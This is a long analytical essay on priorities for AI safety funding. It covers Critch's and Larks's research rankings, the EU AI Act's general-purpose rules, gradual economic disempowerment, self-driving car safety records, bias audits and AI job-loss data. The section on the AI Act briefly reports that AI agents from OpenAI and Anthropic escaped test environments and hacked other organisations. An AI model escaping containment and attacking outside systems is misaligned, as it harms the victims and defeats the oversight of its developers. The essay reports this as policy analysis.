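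The case for accountability is mostly about companies. In 2020, a company could train a potentially dangerous system in private and make up its own safety rules, while a pharmaceutical company needed certification before making a synthetic virus, and then had to follow standard procedures and let outside auditors check them. Critch hoped that researchers who got used to asking whether AI products were accountable would start asking the same about AI companies. He valued Europe's data protection law, however flawed, for a similar reason, because governments no longer had to argue about whether to regulate companies' use of data at all. Larks thought the law was harmful.

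Even on Critch's figures, fairness research isn't an obvious choice for a grant. Critch thought it was much less neglected in 2020 than in 2015, and expected that trend to continue. He also noted that most fairness researchers don't have existential safety in mind, and was more enthusiastic about people who would apply the field's ideas to society-wide risks.

### Objections to Critch's scores

Paul Christiano, an alignment researcher known for work on training AI with human feedback, questioned the claim that robustness research mainly brings release dates forward. Critch was assuming that companies release a product once its reliability reaches a fixed level. Christiano thought it more plausible that they trade reliability off against other qualities. If a company releases a product when its reliability and speed add up to a certain total, then research that improves reliability makes the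 released products more reliable and slightly slower. Critch replied that reliability matters so much in these decisions that it's roughly right to treat it as the only factor. Neither offered data. The worry about earlier releases would also apply to fairness research, because a hiring tool that passes a bias audit is easier to sell, and Critch gave fairness a 6.

Critch's own arithmetic is a reason to question the low score for robustness. If people use AI for some operation a million times, each use must be about 99.99994% likely to be safe for there to be a 55% chance that none ends in catastrophe (0.9999994^1,000,000 ≈ 0.55). Critch asks how anyone could know from a thousand controlled trials that an operation would be this safe after conditions changed. Christiano pointed out that answering such questions is basically the goal of robustness research.

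Christiano's larger objection was that Critch had left out the standard argument for alignment, which is that AI systems much more competent than people might pursue things nobody wants, and that developers can prevent this if they can control what their systems pursue. Critch had discussed alignment only as a metaphor for fitting AI to human society and as a way to build powerful systems that make the world safer, the second of which Critch thought amounted to taking over the world. Christiano replied that aligned systems might also help people negotiate and draft agreements.

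Critch answered that giving everybody a more powerful and obedient system doesn't make a society better at surviving. He argued that to fit into society, a system also has to be transparent and visibly fair, or people will fight over what it is doing. He assigned the largest share of his estimated risk to failures other than individual systems being misaligned with their users or makers. Christiano agreed that such problems matter, but would address them by improving laws and institutions directly, or by making AI better at tasks that help society govern itself. He doubted that computer scientists were the best people for much of this work.

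Another commenter argued that companies would need research from the low-scoring fields to meet the demands Critch cares about. A demand for fairness is vague, so an engineer has to work out which behaviour counts as fair, train the system to behave that way and make sure it still does so in new situations. Preference learning and robustness research cover most of that work. If the commenter is right, Critch's scores undervalue research that his own mechanism depends on.

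A commenter who had worked for a medical equipment company doubted that a lack of techniques was holding back regulation. The commenter said that makers of diagnostic software already had to document each step of development and let a regulator inspect the records, and that governments could ask the same of AI companies without any new computer science. Someone else objected that demands for accountability are often unjust or useless, for example when established companies influence the rules to keep out competitors. Critch conceded that researchers should support only legitimate demands, but still valued fairness research because it gets technical people to think about the subject at all.

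A funder can turn these objections into questions for applicants. Which demand would the result help to meet, and does anyone with influence say that companies can't meet it? Would meeting it make extinction less likely, or just make one product better? An applicant building a tool that lets outsiders audit any company's model can answer these questions much better than an applicant developing a more accurate measure of bias in one company's hiring software.

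### The EU AI Act as a test

The European Union's AI Act is a rough test of whether rules about particular uses of AI can grow into rules about general-purpose systems. The European Commission proposed it in April 2021. As Uuk recounts in *ChatGPT Didn't Break the AI Act. It Showed Why Adaptive Regulation Matters* (2026), the draft regulated AI by use, so software for screening job applicants would face strict obligations and a spam filter would not. This left a gap for models that could be built into thousands of different products.

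In November 2021, Slovenia, which then chaired the council of EU governments, proposed an article that made explicit the gap in the Act's coverage of general-purpose systems. Selling such a system would not by itself bring the seller under the Act, and whoever put it to a high-risk use would take on the duties instead. Readers disagreed about the proposal in *How do they define general purpose AI systems?*, a discussion on the Effective Altruism Forum. One found the exemption strange even if only present harms matter, since a biased product might get its bias from a general-purpose component. Another preferred no regulation to the wrong kind. The person who posted the text was pleased that an important government was considering general AI at all.

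Larks criticized the draft that December because it concentrated on uses rather than on how powerful a system was, exempted AGI outside the high-risk uses, and didn't seem to cover systems before they went on sale. Larks thought the rules would miss much of the work at DeepMind, Google's London-based AI laboratory, because Britain had left the EU, much of the research came before any product, and AGI was explicitly not the focus. Larks accepted that the new institutions could in theory regulate AGI later, but noted that the EU often fails to amend flawed regulations and that politicians might lose interest.

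By then several groups were pressing for change. According to Uuk, the Future of Life Institute and others had warned about the gap in August 2021. Uuk works for the institute, a non-profit concerned with large-scale risks from technology, and helped shape the eventual rules, so he has a stake in this history. The University of Cambridge's Centre for the Study of Existential Risk (CSER) also asked the Commission to consider how to regulate high-risk uses of general-purpose systems.

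The Future of Life Institute's *General Purpose AI and the AI Act* (2022) makes its case without mentioning extinction. It cites anti-Muslim bias in OpenAI's language model GPT-3, and models that had spread extremist content or revealed personal data. It argues that a flaw in a general-purpose model could affect hundreds of products built on it. It also reports an economic argument from ALLAI, an organisation that promotes responsible AI. If a model's developer had no duties, small European companies using the model would have to make it comply, which they might be unable to do.

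BSA, a software industry group, argued that including general-purpose AI would defeat the purpose of a law designed around high-risk uses. This differs somewhat from the excuse Critch predicted. Feasibility did matter to the debate, but the people who claimed compliance might be impossible wanted more regulation, and they used the claim as a reason to move the duties from small companies to the developers.

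Researchers who study bias and other present harms joined in later. In *Five considerations to guide the regulation of "General Purpose AI"*, Gebru, Hanna and colleagues (2023) argued that companies building on a model can't remove certain harms, such as hateful output or leaks of private data, because the causes lie in the original model. More than 50 organisations and individuals signed it, according to the AI Now Institute, which helped lead the effort. Timnit Gebru, a prominent critic of the AGI-safety movement, wanted much the same change to the law as the Future of Life Institute.

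EU governments agreed in late 2022 that developers of general-purpose systems should have some obligations. The European Parliament added a tiered scheme in June 2023, and negotiators reconciled the two versions that December. Every developer of a general-purpose model must now publish a summary of its training data and have a policy for complying with copyright law. They must also write technical documentation and give information to companies that build on the model, though open-source developers are usually exempt from these two duties. Developers of the most capable models must also test them for dangerous behaviour, protect them against theft and attack, and report serious incidents.

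These duties began in August 2025, and the Commission gained the power to enforce them a year later. It can demand information, evaluate models, order a company to reduce a risk or withdraw a model, and impose fines of up to 3% of worldwide annual turnover. Its AI Office had more than 125 staff by July 2026. Wharton's *Developments in Accountable AI* notes that much of the EU's regulatory attention has moved to these rules.

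The first big cases may concern a weakness that Larks noticed, which is that the Act exempts research. In the summer of 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic both disclosed that their AI agents had escaped from test environments and hacked other organisations. Bloomberg's *Anthropic, OpenAI Face Formal EU Probes Over AI Agent Escapes* reported in December that the Commission planned to open formal proceedings that month or in January. The Commission has said only that it is assessing the companies' replies to its questions. Bloomberg's sources think the Commission could treat the breaches as a failure to assess risk, but Stanciuc (2026), in *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom*, reports that legal experts have questioned whether the law reaches that far.

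So Larks was wrong about how the Act would turn out, but may have been right about how the EU treats finished laws. The big change came while the Act was still a draft, and a draft is much easier to change than a finished law. Gstrein, Haleem and Zwitter (2024), in *General-purpose AI regulation and the European Union AI Act*, call the result a significant shift towards acting before harm occurs, but they doubt how enforceable it will be. Nobody yet knows whether the Act has made a catastrophe less likely.

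### What earlier domain work contributed to the Act

When an organisation founded to prevent large-scale catastrophe tried to persuade European legislators, it drew some of its arguments from domain work on bias and privacy. Concern about uses such as hiring had also given the Commission a reason to propose a law, and it's easier to add an article to a draft than to start a new law.

There is also some support for Critch's mechanism. Gebru and colleagues point to existing formats for documenting datasets and models, two of which Gebru helped develop, largely out of concern about bias. Once such formats exist, a company can hardly claim that it has no way to document a model. This connection is plausible but has not been demonstrated, and much of what the Act requires looks like the ordinary record-keeping that the medical equipment veteran had in mind.

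Other causes may have mattered more. Sarah Myers West, who helped lead the 2023 effort, said in NBC Washington's *Europe Should Make Its A.I. Regulations More Sweeping, Prominent Experts Urge* that the attention around ChatGPT had made the general-purpose clause more visible. ChatGPT probably explains much of the urgency in Parliament, but it can't explain everything, because governments had already been negotiating the point for a year when ChatGPT appeared in late 2022. The AI Office's safety unit concentrates on dangers such as large-scale cyberattacks and chemical or biological weapons, and it's hard to trace that focus to research on hiring or policing.

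The most useful findings were about GPT-3, which was already a general-purpose model. A study of bias in a purpose-built résumé filter would have done little to show that legislators should regulate general-purpose models. A funder who wants to repeat this success should therefore prefer research on harms that come from the underlying model.

### Losing control through the economy

Critch's ten fields don't include unemployment. Larks thought in 2021 that fears about jobs were exaggerated until AGI arrives, and that by then there would be bigger concerns. *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) argues that people being economically useless would be one of those bigger concerns.

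"Gradual Disempowerment" argues that institutions serve people as well as they do partly because of voting and consumer choice, and partly because they need people. Companies need workers, who then have wages to spend, and governments need taxpayers, officials and soldiers. A government that treats its citizens badly enough risks strikes, lost revenue and an army that refuses to fire on a crowd. AI that could replace people cheaply at nearly everything would remove this dependence.

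Wages would then shrink as a share of income, and companies would profit more from serving other companies or the owners of the machines than from serving ordinary people. A government funded by taxes on AI companies could neglect its citizens, as oil states can, because it would not depend on them for revenue. With automated police, it would also have less to fear from protests. Each loss makes the others harder to reverse, because rich companies can lobby governments and influence what people read and watch. None of this requires an AI to seize power or disobey its owner. Anyone who refused to hand work over to AI would lose out to competitors who handed it over. Kulveit and colleagues conclude that humanity could permanently lose its influence over the future, and that this could amount to an existential catastrophe.

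Christiano's reply to Critch is also an objection to this argument. He argues that people whose AI systems really represent their interests could ask those systems for warnings and for help changing the law while they still had bargaining power. On that view, alignment research remains the best protection. But someone whose AI gives excellent advice may still lack the money or leverage to follow it.

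In 2021, Larks objected on economic grounds to an earlier story by Critch in which competition between AI companies eventually destroys humanity. Larks argued that fierce competition normally benefits customers, and that companies under that much pressure couldn't risk antagonising people whom AI had made enormously rich. This is a good reply if the wealth is widely shared, but Kulveit and colleagues worry about a world in which most people have little to spend.

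Pensioners are another difficulty for the argument. Most of them don't work, yet politicians in many democracies court them because they vote and own property. People might keep their influence in the same way after machines take their jobs. But pensioners live in countries that still depend on workers, and no democracy has tried to run without workers. It's also possible that a small group of owners would stay in control of the machines, which would be terrible for everyone else but different from humanity as a whole losing control.

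If the argument is even partly right, some research on unemployment belongs within existential safety. For this purpose, whether people who lose their jobs to AI keep any power matters more than how many jobs it has already displaced. Relevant work could include a study of how citizens of oil states have kept or lost political influence, or a design for giving the public a stake in AI companies that later governments couldn't easily take away. Comparing retraining schemes for lorry drivers still wouldn't qualify, since it might help the drivers find new work without affecting how much power people have once machines can do that work too.

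### Funding present harms for their own sake

Critch and Kulveit's team widen the test for funding, but a proposal must still make extinction or something comparable less likely. In September 2025, Müller and Spielkamp rejected that requirement in *Focus Attention on Accountability for AI*, written for AlgorithmWatch, a non-profit that investigates how automated systems affect people. They say they take long-term risks seriously but don't want to set priorities based on AGI.

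Müller and Spielkamp object to treating AGI as inevitable because the debate then turns to how to align it, and people stop asking what kinds of AI they want and who should build them. They also call AGI a speculative assumption. That objection is less persuasive now that AI does a growing share of AI research, but the political question of what kinds of AI to build, and who should build them, remains whether or not AGI is close.

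Müller and Spielkamp also distrust the calculations used to rank extinction above other problems. If a donor multiplies even a 1% chance of extinction by all the people who might ever live, the result outweighs any present injustice. But the 1% is people's judgement about something that has never happened, so the result looks far more exact than it is. They also suspect that such estimates are biased towards risks with short, easily modelled chains of causes, though they admit that this needs more research. Human rights abuses, for example, could weaken democracies, which might then fail to cooperate against the next serious threat. They consider this about as plausible a route to collapse as misaligned AI.

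Their deepest objection is moral. Dignity and justice are hard to quantify, so a method based on calculation gives them too little weight while appearing neutral. Many people think that benefits elsewhere cannot cancel out a violation of someone's basic rights.

Donors who prioritise by scale and neglect can defend their arithmetic well without counting future generations. About eight billion people are alive today, so a 1% chance of killing all of them is 80 million expected deaths. A donor who distrusts that 1% can cut it by a factor of ten and still have 8 million. Estimates of how much a particular grant would reduce the risk are weaker. Nobody knows this to within a factor of ten, or probably a hundred, so the charge of false precision seems fair here.

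The donors' answer on rights is less complete. Respecting rights limits what a donor may do to people, but it doesn't obviously require spending on one group's rights before another group's survival. Someone who refuses to fund a bias study hasn't discriminated against anybody. But a donor whose fortune comes from AI companies may owe something to people harmed by those companies' products, and the existence of larger problems would not remove that obligation.

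It is harder to settle which work is more neglected. The distraction argument depends on the premise that extinction risk gets more than its share of money and attention, and Bristow, Thorburn and Acosta-Navas (2023) note in *Views on AI aren't binary* that some alignment researchers dispute this. Bristow and colleagues trace much of the quarrel to different estimates of how likely uncontrollable AI is. They also trace it to a difference in values that more evidence about AGI wouldn't settle: whether to protect as many people as possible or to put the worst off first.

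A funder who cares about both AGI safety and present harms can set aside separate money for present harms and judge that work by how much it reduces them. A hiring-bias project would then compete for that money with, say, legal aid for rejected job applicants. Grant applicants would also have less reason to add material about superintelligence to their proposals.

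## Whether the work would be done without the grant

A project can be worth doing and still be a poor use of a grant if somebody else would have paid for it about as soon. Larks relied on this argument most for self-driving cars, expecting private companies to make them safe "by themselves". Larks dismissed work on bias and unemployment mainly for other reasons, but a funder who rejects those reasons still has to ask whether someone else would do the work.

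### Estimating replaceability

Global health funders have faced this question for years. GiveWell, a charity evaluator that recommends grants mostly in poor countries, gives the example of a $10 million vaccine programme that looks worth funding but that the government might have paid for anyway. If it would have, the children get their vaccines either way, and the grant frees $10 million of government money for a lower-priority programme. The donor has in effect funded that programme instead of the vaccines.

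Let p be the chance that somebody else would pay, V the value of the project, and A the value of whatever the other payer does with the money it saves. The grant is then worth

(1 − p)V + pA

Suppose a project is worth 10 units, and there is a 60% chance that someone else would pay for it without the grant. If the grant saves them that money, they will spend it on something worth 2 units. The grant is then worth 0.4 × 10 + 0.6 × 2 = 5.2 units, about half the project's value. For somebody worried about AGI, the value of what the other payer does with the money could even be negative, since an AI company that doesn't have to pay for a safety study can spend the money on getting to market sooner.

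The formula leaves out timing. If a company would have done the work two years later, the grant gets it done two years sooner. For a hiring tool, that could mean two more years of fairer decisions for everyone who applies through it. For AGI work, the value of those two years depends on when the result is needed. They could matter enormously if a dangerous system arrives during that time, and hardly at all if it arrives a decade later.

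It's hard to estimate p. In the notes to GiveWell's *Center for Global Development* (2024), the chance that other funders would pay for seasonal malaria medicine ranges from 10% to 65%, depending on the place. GiveWell cuts its estimate of the medicine's cost-effectiveness in Burkina Faso by about 43% for this reason, but thinks the right cut could easily be from 23% to 64%. It calls these guesses speculative. Because it was so unsure, it paid $197,000 for a study that would ask health ministries and other large funders why they weren't already paying for the programmes it favours.

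GiveWell has also looked back at malaria-net distributions from 2012 and 2013 to see whether other funders stepped in. An AI funder could do the same with little effort by asking every applicant it rejected three years ago what happened to their project. If most of the projects went ahead anyway, the funder's grants probably change less than it thinks. It would need to interpret the answers carefully, because the rejected projects may have been weaker than the accepted ones and so less likely to find money elsewhere.

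A funder assessing a new proposal can start by asking whether the company whose product causes the harm has a reason to fix it. Do customers find out about the failure, and do they leave because of it? If they don't find out, could an injured person sue, and would they know that they had been injured? Can a regulator take the product off the market, and does it get the information it would need? The funder can then ask whether others, including governments, universities and insurers, would pay for the work.

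A company may fix a problem without telling anyone how. For example, a carmaker that works out why its cars misjudge cyclists will fix its own cars but may keep the method to itself. So even in an industry with plenty of money, published methods, shared data and tests by outsiders are often less likely to exist without a grant than the fix itself.

### Self-driving cars

Larks claimed that autonomous vehicle accidents are local, so they don't threaten humanity, and that companies have strong reasons to prevent them. The first claim is right when ranking car safety against extinction, but crashes aren't as local as they used to be. Every car in a fleet runs the same software, so one fault can affect them all. When Waymo, the self-driving company owned by Google's parent Alphabet, recalled its software in November 2026, the recall covered its whole fleet.

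There was already evidence against the second claim when Larks made it. In March 2018 an Uber test car killed Elaine Herzberg, who was wheeling a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. Federal investigators found that the car had detected her 5.6 seconds before the impact. Its software repeatedly changed how it classified her and had no provision for pedestrians crossing the road outside a crosswalk. Uber disabled the car's factory-fitted emergency braking whenever its own system was driving, and the safety operator was looking at a phone.

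Uber had strong commercial reasons to avoid killing someone, and it still ran its tests this way. In the 2019 review, Larks praised an essay by Jeff Kaufman, a software engineer, which argued that Uber had been grossly negligent, but also repeated that private companies "should have good incentives". These two opinions are compatible if incentives work by driving careless companies out. Uber did sell its self-driving unit in 2020, but incentives of that kind take effect only after somebody has been hurt.

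Cruise, which belonged to General Motors, is the better example of the process. In October 2023 a human driver in San Francisco hit a pedestrian and threw her into the path of a Cruise car. The Cruise car hit her too, stopped, and then tried to pull over with her underneath it, dragging her about 20 feet. Three weeks later, California's Department of Motor Vehicles suspended the company's driverless permits, saying that one reason was that Cruise had misrepresented safety information. Cruise halted its driverless cars across the country, and its chief executive resigned. The company later admitted giving federal investigators a false report. General Motors stopped funding the robotaxi business at the end of 2024, after spending more than $10 billion.

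That is about as severe as commercial punishment gets, and it partly supports Larks. According to a California State Assembly paper, Cruise lost its permits to carry the public and to test without a human operator, which left Waymo as the only company with a deployment permit. But it was a regulator that brought Cruise down, after finding out something the company hadn't made clear, rather than customers switching to a safer rival.

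#### What Waymo's record shows

Waymo has by far the best published safety record. By Waymo's own count, its cars had driven 271.3 million miles without a human driver by the end of June 2026, in and around Phoenix, San Francisco, Los Angeles, Austin and Atlanta. Over that distance, they were in 82% fewer crashes that caused an injury than human drivers would have been, and 95% fewer that caused a serious injury or death. There were 93% fewer injury crashes involving pedestrians and 86% fewer involving cyclists. These figures include every crash a Waymo car was in, whoever caused it.

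The human baseline comes from police records for the same areas. Waymo leaves out freeways and gives more weight to the parts of each city where its cars drive most. It also adjusts the human injury rate upward because about 32% of injury crashes are never reported to the police. Without this adjustment, the 82% reduction would still be roughly 74%. The figure for serious injuries doesn't use the adjustment.

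The choice of streets matters more. Waymo's injury-crash rate is similar in San Francisco (0.67 per million miles) and Phoenix (0.56), but it reports a 90% reduction in San Francisco and 71% in Phoenix because its human-driver baseline is more than three times as high in San Francisco.

Waymo's staff did this analysis, though they have published the method in peer-reviewed journals and let anyone download the data. The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a research body funded by American car insurers, made a separate comparison. According to ConsumerAffairs' *Waymo driverless cars crash less often than human drivers, IIHS study finds*, IIHS researchers read 736 federal crash reports on automated vehicles and judged that an ordinary driver would have reported only 22% of the crashes to the police. They then compared crashes of that kind with human drivers' record.

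| | Waymo's analysis | IIHS analysis |
|---|---|---|
| Driverless miles | 271.3 million | About 50 million |
| Period | To June 2026 | 2021 to 2024 |
| Cities | Five | Four, without Atlanta |
| Crashes a driver would report to police | Not a headline figure | 68% fewer |
| Crashes with any injury | 82% fewer | 81% fewer |
| Crashes with serious injury or death | 95% fewer | Not reported |

The agreement on injuries is reassuring, although Waymo presumably counted the institute's 50 million miles too, so the two analyses cover some of the same driving. TechSpot's *Waymo robotaxis crashed 68% less often than human drivers* (2026) gives the rates as 1.28 crashes per million miles for Waymo and 4.06 for people. The reduction was 76% in Phoenix but only 35% in San Francisco, and in Austin Waymo crashed 4% more often, though the sample there was small.

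Some uncertainty remains about the worst accidents. The 95% reduction in serious crashes is based on about three crashes, compared with the 58 predicted by the human baseline. Clubic's *Waymo affirme avoir évité 841 blessures en 271 millions de miles* notes that Waymo hasn't driven far enough to report on deaths alone.

Critics also dislike the baseline. Infobae's *Los carros Waymo sin conductor de Google lograron 82% menos accidentes* (2026) reports the objection that comparing new cars full of sensors with an average that includes old cars and distracted drivers mostly demonstrates the value of automatic emergency braking. That is a fair point about what deserves the credit, but it matters less to a pedestrian, or to a funder who wants to know whether the company has made its cars safe. Phil Koopman, an autonomous-vehicle safety specialist at Carnegie Mellon University, makes the more awkward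 complaint that summary dashboards can serve as public relations and draw attention away from unusual failures.

#### Failures that the crash figures miss

Most of Waymo's troubles in 2025 and 2026 have been failures of this unusual kind. Schools in Austin recorded 19 times that its cars illegally passed a school bus, once while a pupil was crossing the road, and schools in Atlanta recorded six. Waymo recalled more than 3,000 vehicles in December 2025 to fix the software. The Straits Times' *US opens probe into Waymo vehicles over school bus safety violations* reports that most of the violations came after Waymo said the fix was in place. In November 2026 the federal car-safety regulator, the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration, opened an inquiry into whether the fix had worked. Waymo replied that it has improved how its cars behave around buses and has had no citations since March.

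Something similar happened on freeways. Waymo recalled 3,871 vehicles after incidents in Phoenix and the San Francisco Bay Area in April and May 2026 (eWeek, *Waymo Pulls Nearly 4,000 Robotaxis From Freeways After Recall*). The cars later returned to freeways. On November 5 one drove into a construction zone, and the next day another tried to overtake police officers who were slowing traffic (SlashGear, *California Bans Waymo From Freeways As Mishaps Stack Up*). California then banned the cars from its freeways as an "imminent hazard" (Kelety, 2026, *California bans Waymo autonomous vehicles from state freeways*), and Waymo suspended freeway rides everywhere else.

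Waymo filed two more recalls on November 19, covering 4,488 vehicles according to *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day* (Rivers, 2026). One concerns closed freeway lanes, and the other, which followed a collision, concerns police officers directing traffic by hand. The Straits Times' *Waymo recalls self-driving cars over closed freeway lanes, manual traffic control* adds that Waymo knew of no collisions or injuries in the closed lanes but was still working on a remedy. Federal investigators are also looking into a January 2026 crash in which a Waymo car struck a child near a school in Santa Monica, causing minor injuries.

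Almost none of this could have shown up in the 82% figure, because Waymo's comparison leaves out freeways, and passing a school bus isn't a crash unless the car hits someone. So Waymo's cars can be much safer than people in ordinary traffic and still be worse at a few things that any learner driver knows. School staff and regulators pressed the company about those failures.

#### Other companies

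Much less is known about Waymo's competitors. The insurers' researchers could calculate a crash rate only for Waymo, because it discloses its mileage voluntarily and its competitors aren't required to disclose theirs. Tesla began carrying the public in its Cybercab, a purpose-built robotaxi, in Austin in the summer of 2026. UA.News' *Tesla Cybercab involved in eight crashes in the US in two months* reports on an analysis of federal records by the news site Electrek. Four of the crashes happened without a driver and were minor, and the Cybercab wasn't at fault in two of those. The other four, including one at 53 mph, happened with a test driver, and Tesla withheld the descriptions as confidential business information.

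Insider Monkey's *Tesla (TSLA)’s Driverless Cybercab Draws a Federal Safety Probe* reports that the federal regulator opened an investigation in September. Without a mileage figure, we can't tell from eight crashes whether the Cybercab is safer or more dangerous than a human driver.

So Waymo's record shows that a company can make a driverless car much safer than the average driver without help from charity, but not that companies in general will. Of the four companies discussed here, one left the business after its car killed a pedestrian, one lost its permits, and one publishes too little for anyone to judge how safe its cars are.

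For a funder, Larks's conclusion is stronger than the reasoning behind it. Alphabet can pay engineers to stop its cars passing school buses, and it has good reason to because it fears another ban. A grant for that purpose would almost entirely replace money the company would have spent anyway. Even independent checking could be funded by insurers, who want to know which cars crash. Public authorities are doing more too. California DMV's *New Autonomous Vehicle Regulations Strengthen Oversight and Enforcement, Authorize Trucks and Transit* describes new rules that require more data and let officials order driverless cars out of an emergency area.

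The main gap is in disclosure. David Harkey, the president of IIHS, has said that the present system of data collection isn't good enough to keep monitoring the cars as fleets grow. No company has much reason to change this alone, so a small grant to press for compulsory mileage reporting might make a difference. A funder could reasonably pay for that to reduce road deaths, but would need a further reason if its goal were AGI safety.

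### Bias

Larks objected to bias research on different grounds. In 2018 Larks thought that most discussion of it came from writers annoyed that systems were learning from data instead of from the writers' own moral views. In 2019 Larks called the concerns "essentially political" but accepted that they had some connection to value learning. Larks did not say in either remark that companies will deal with bias themselves. And if the subject is political, its funding is likely to depend on who is in power.

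That is roughly what has happened in the United States. In 2019 the National Science Foundation, the main public funder of American computer science, and Amazon each agreed to provide $10 million for research on fairness in AI. In April 2025 the foundation began cancelling grants that no longer fitted its priorities, including many on diversity and inclusion. That month President Trump ordered federal agencies to give low priority to enforcing rules against disparate impact, where a practice disadvantages one group without intent to discriminate.

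Public funding has been cut, but in October 2025 ten American foundations, including MacArthur and Ford, promised $500 million over five years to Humanity AI, a programme covering democracy, education, work, culture and security. It's hard to say how much of this will go to audits of hiring or lending software. The public cuts make such work less likely to be done without the grant than it was in 2018, while the foundations' promise makes it more likely. A given project may be affected by only one of these changes, so a funder should ask applicants whether they have approached the foundations and, if they lost a federal grant, what has replaced it.

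#### What the law asks of companies

Private lawsuits are still possible because American employment law covers disparate impact whatever the agencies choose to enforce. In 2025 a federal judge let an age-discrimination case against Workday, which sells hiring software, go forward on behalf of applicants across the country. The case matters because software sellers had hoped that only the employers using their products would be liable.

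New York City goes further, requiring employers who rely on automated hiring tools to get an independent bias audit every year and publish the results. *Null Compliance* (Wright et al., 2024) checked 391 employers and found audits from 18. The other 373 weren't necessarily breaking the law, because it applies only if a tool largely replaces human judgement, and employers decide for themselves whether theirs does. The state comptroller reported in December 2025 that the city's enforcement office had found one problem among 32 companies, where the comptroller's own auditors found at least 17 possible problems.

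So a company has a legal duty that it can mostly ignore. In California, by contrast, an official could take Waymo's cars off the freeway within days of a mistake.

#### What audits find

Recent audits have found large effects in different directions. In *Gender, Race, and Intersectional Bias in Resume Screening via Language Model Retrieval* (2024), Wilson and Caliskan had three models rank résumés for nine occupations after changing the names on them. The models preferred names associated with white people in 85% of the tests and names associated with women in only 11%. Karvonen and Marks, also discussed in the section on read-through, found that newer chat models favoured Black candidates and women. The two teams used different kinds of model and gave them different tasks, and an employer can't assume that a tool it buys resembles either.

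*Measuring and Mitigating Racial Disparities in Large Language Model Mortgage Underwriting* (Bowen et al., 2024) tested language models on real mortgage applications with the applicant's race and credit score altered. A Black applicant needed a credit score about 120 points higher than a white applicant's to have the same chance of approval. Telling the model to avoid bias removed most of the gap. This is encouraging and easy to do, but such instructions proved fragile in Karvonen and Marks's hiring experiments.

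These experiments test models, so they can't show how often lenders and employers make biased decisions in practice. A large part of the problem is that outsiders seldom get to test the finished product with the company's own settings and applicants.

#### Where companies have no reason to act

Bias in hiring software is harder to notice than a robotaxi hitting someone, because rejected applicants can't see who was accepted. The employer, not the applicant, buys the software, usually to save time, and may never learn about the good candidates it rejected. A seller that checks for bias also creates a record that a claimant's lawyer can ask for later. A careful company might still check, but one that only follows its incentives could decide not to.

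Some evidence suggests that outside audits lead companies to fix flaws they might otherwise leave. In 2018 Joy Buolamwini and Timnit Gebru published an audit of software that guesses a person's gender from a photograph, naming Microsoft, IBM and the Chinese company Face++. Raji and Buolamwini (2019) retested the products in *Actionable Auditing* and found that all three companies had released new versions within seven months. Error rates for darker-skinned women had fallen by 17.7 to 30.4 percentage points. Amazon and Kairos, which the first audit hadn't named, misclassified 31% and 23% of darker-skinned women.

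This comparison comes closer than most evidence to showing what would have happened without the audit, but it isn't an experiment. Raji and Buolamwini had no earlier results for Amazon and Kairos, so those two might also have been improving. The three named companies might already have been developing better versions. But the seven months and the size of the gap make it likely that the audit at least hurried those three.

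Whether work in this field would be done without a grant therefore depends on who does it. A software seller should pay to fix its own product, and a grant that helps it do so mostly benefits its shareholders. Nobody has an obvious commercial reason to compare all the sellers' products and publish the results by name, so that work may well depend on grants. It would pass this test for a funder who cares about fair hiring, but a funder who cares only about AGI would still need the work to help align AGI.

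### Unemployment

Larks argues against work on unemployment because machines have always replaced people in particular jobs, and new jobs have appeared. Larks attributes present unemployment more to bad economic policy and inflexible labour markets than to robots. Larks also argues that an AI that could replace people in basically every job would already be AGI, or something just as hard to build. By then people should be worrying about survival, and if they solve alignment well enough to survive, they will probably also have solved it well enough to avoid mass unemployment, or at least its bad effects.

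The last step is the weakest, because the people in charge of an aligned system may intend to run a factory without workers. Whether the former workers share in the profits depends on taxes, ownership and politics. Larks partly saw this, writing in the same passage that people would have only their property rights left in such a world. Those rights would be of little help to anyone without much property, a worry that "Gradual Disempowerment" develops at length.

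The earlier steps are about what happens before AGI, and these can be checked against evidence.

#### What payroll and survey data show

*Canaries in the Coal Mine?* (Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen, 2025) has the most worrying result. It uses records from ADP, the largest American payroll company, to compare occupations by how much of the work AI can do. After ChatGPT appeared in late 2022, employment of people aged 22 to 25 in the most exposed occupations, such as software development and customer service, fell by 13% relative to less exposed occupations. There was no similar fall among older workers in the same occupations. The fall was concentrated where people use AI to automate tasks and didn't appear where they mostly use it to help them work.

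Interest rates also rose in 2022, and technology companies had hired too many people during the pandemic. The three economists tried to account for this by comparing workers within the same firm and by leaving out technology companies, and the pattern remained. It's still hard to be sure, because all these things happened at about the same time.

Other studies found little effect. Humlum and Vestergaard (2025), in *Large Language Models, Small Labor Market Effects*, linked surveys of 25,000 Danish workers in 11 exposed occupations to official records of their pay and hours. Many of the workers used chatbots, often with their employer's encouragement, but the study ruled out average effects on earnings or hours of more than a couple of per cent. The Budget Lab at Yale University examined the whole American labour market in October 2025 and found no clear disruption. The mix of occupations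 was changing only slightly faster than it had when the internet arrived.

Findings were similar in early 2026. *Firm Data on AI* (Yotzov et al., 2026) surveyed nearly 6,000 executives in the United States, Britain, Germany and Australia. More than 80% said that AI had made no difference to employment or productivity at their firm over the previous three years. On average, the executives surveyed expected it to cut jobs by 0.7% over the next three. Economists at Anthropic, which has an interest in the answer, reported in March 2026 that unemployment hadn't risen systematically among the workers most exposed to AI. They did find tentative signs that firms were hiring fewer young people into the most exposed occupations.

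These findings conflict less than the headlines about them do. If young people in the most exposed occupations make up 2% of the workforce and 13% of their jobs disappear, total employment falls by about a quarter of one percent. That would be easy to miss in national figures but very noticeable to a new graduate. Denmark may also differ from the United States, and a study of people who already have jobs leaves out those who were never hired.

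So far the data mostly support Larks's view on mass unemployment and cast some doubt on the idea that there is nothing to study before AGI. But the payroll and Danish records end in 2025 or earlier, and AI systems have since become much better at long pieces of work, so a small effect from 2024 chatbots is weak evidence about how 2026 agents will affect employment.

#### Disruption before full replacement

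Larks's argument moves from AI that replaces people in single occupations, which economies have always absorbed, to AI that replaces them in nearly all, but there are many cases in between. An AI that does 60% of the work in an occupation hasn't completely replaced anyone, but 40 people can now do what 100 did. Unless customers buy two and a half times as much, some of the 100 will have to leave. Sometimes customers do, which is one reason past automation often created jobs in the industry it changed. If many occupations reach this stage at once, there will also be fewer of the jobs that displaced workers might have moved to.

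Speed also matters. Economists estimate that competition from Chinese imports eliminated between 2 million and 2.4 million US jobs from 1999 to 2011. Although that was less than 2% of all jobs, and the economy was creating plenty of others, the places that lost their factories were still worse off many years later. The new jobs were often in other towns and went to other people.

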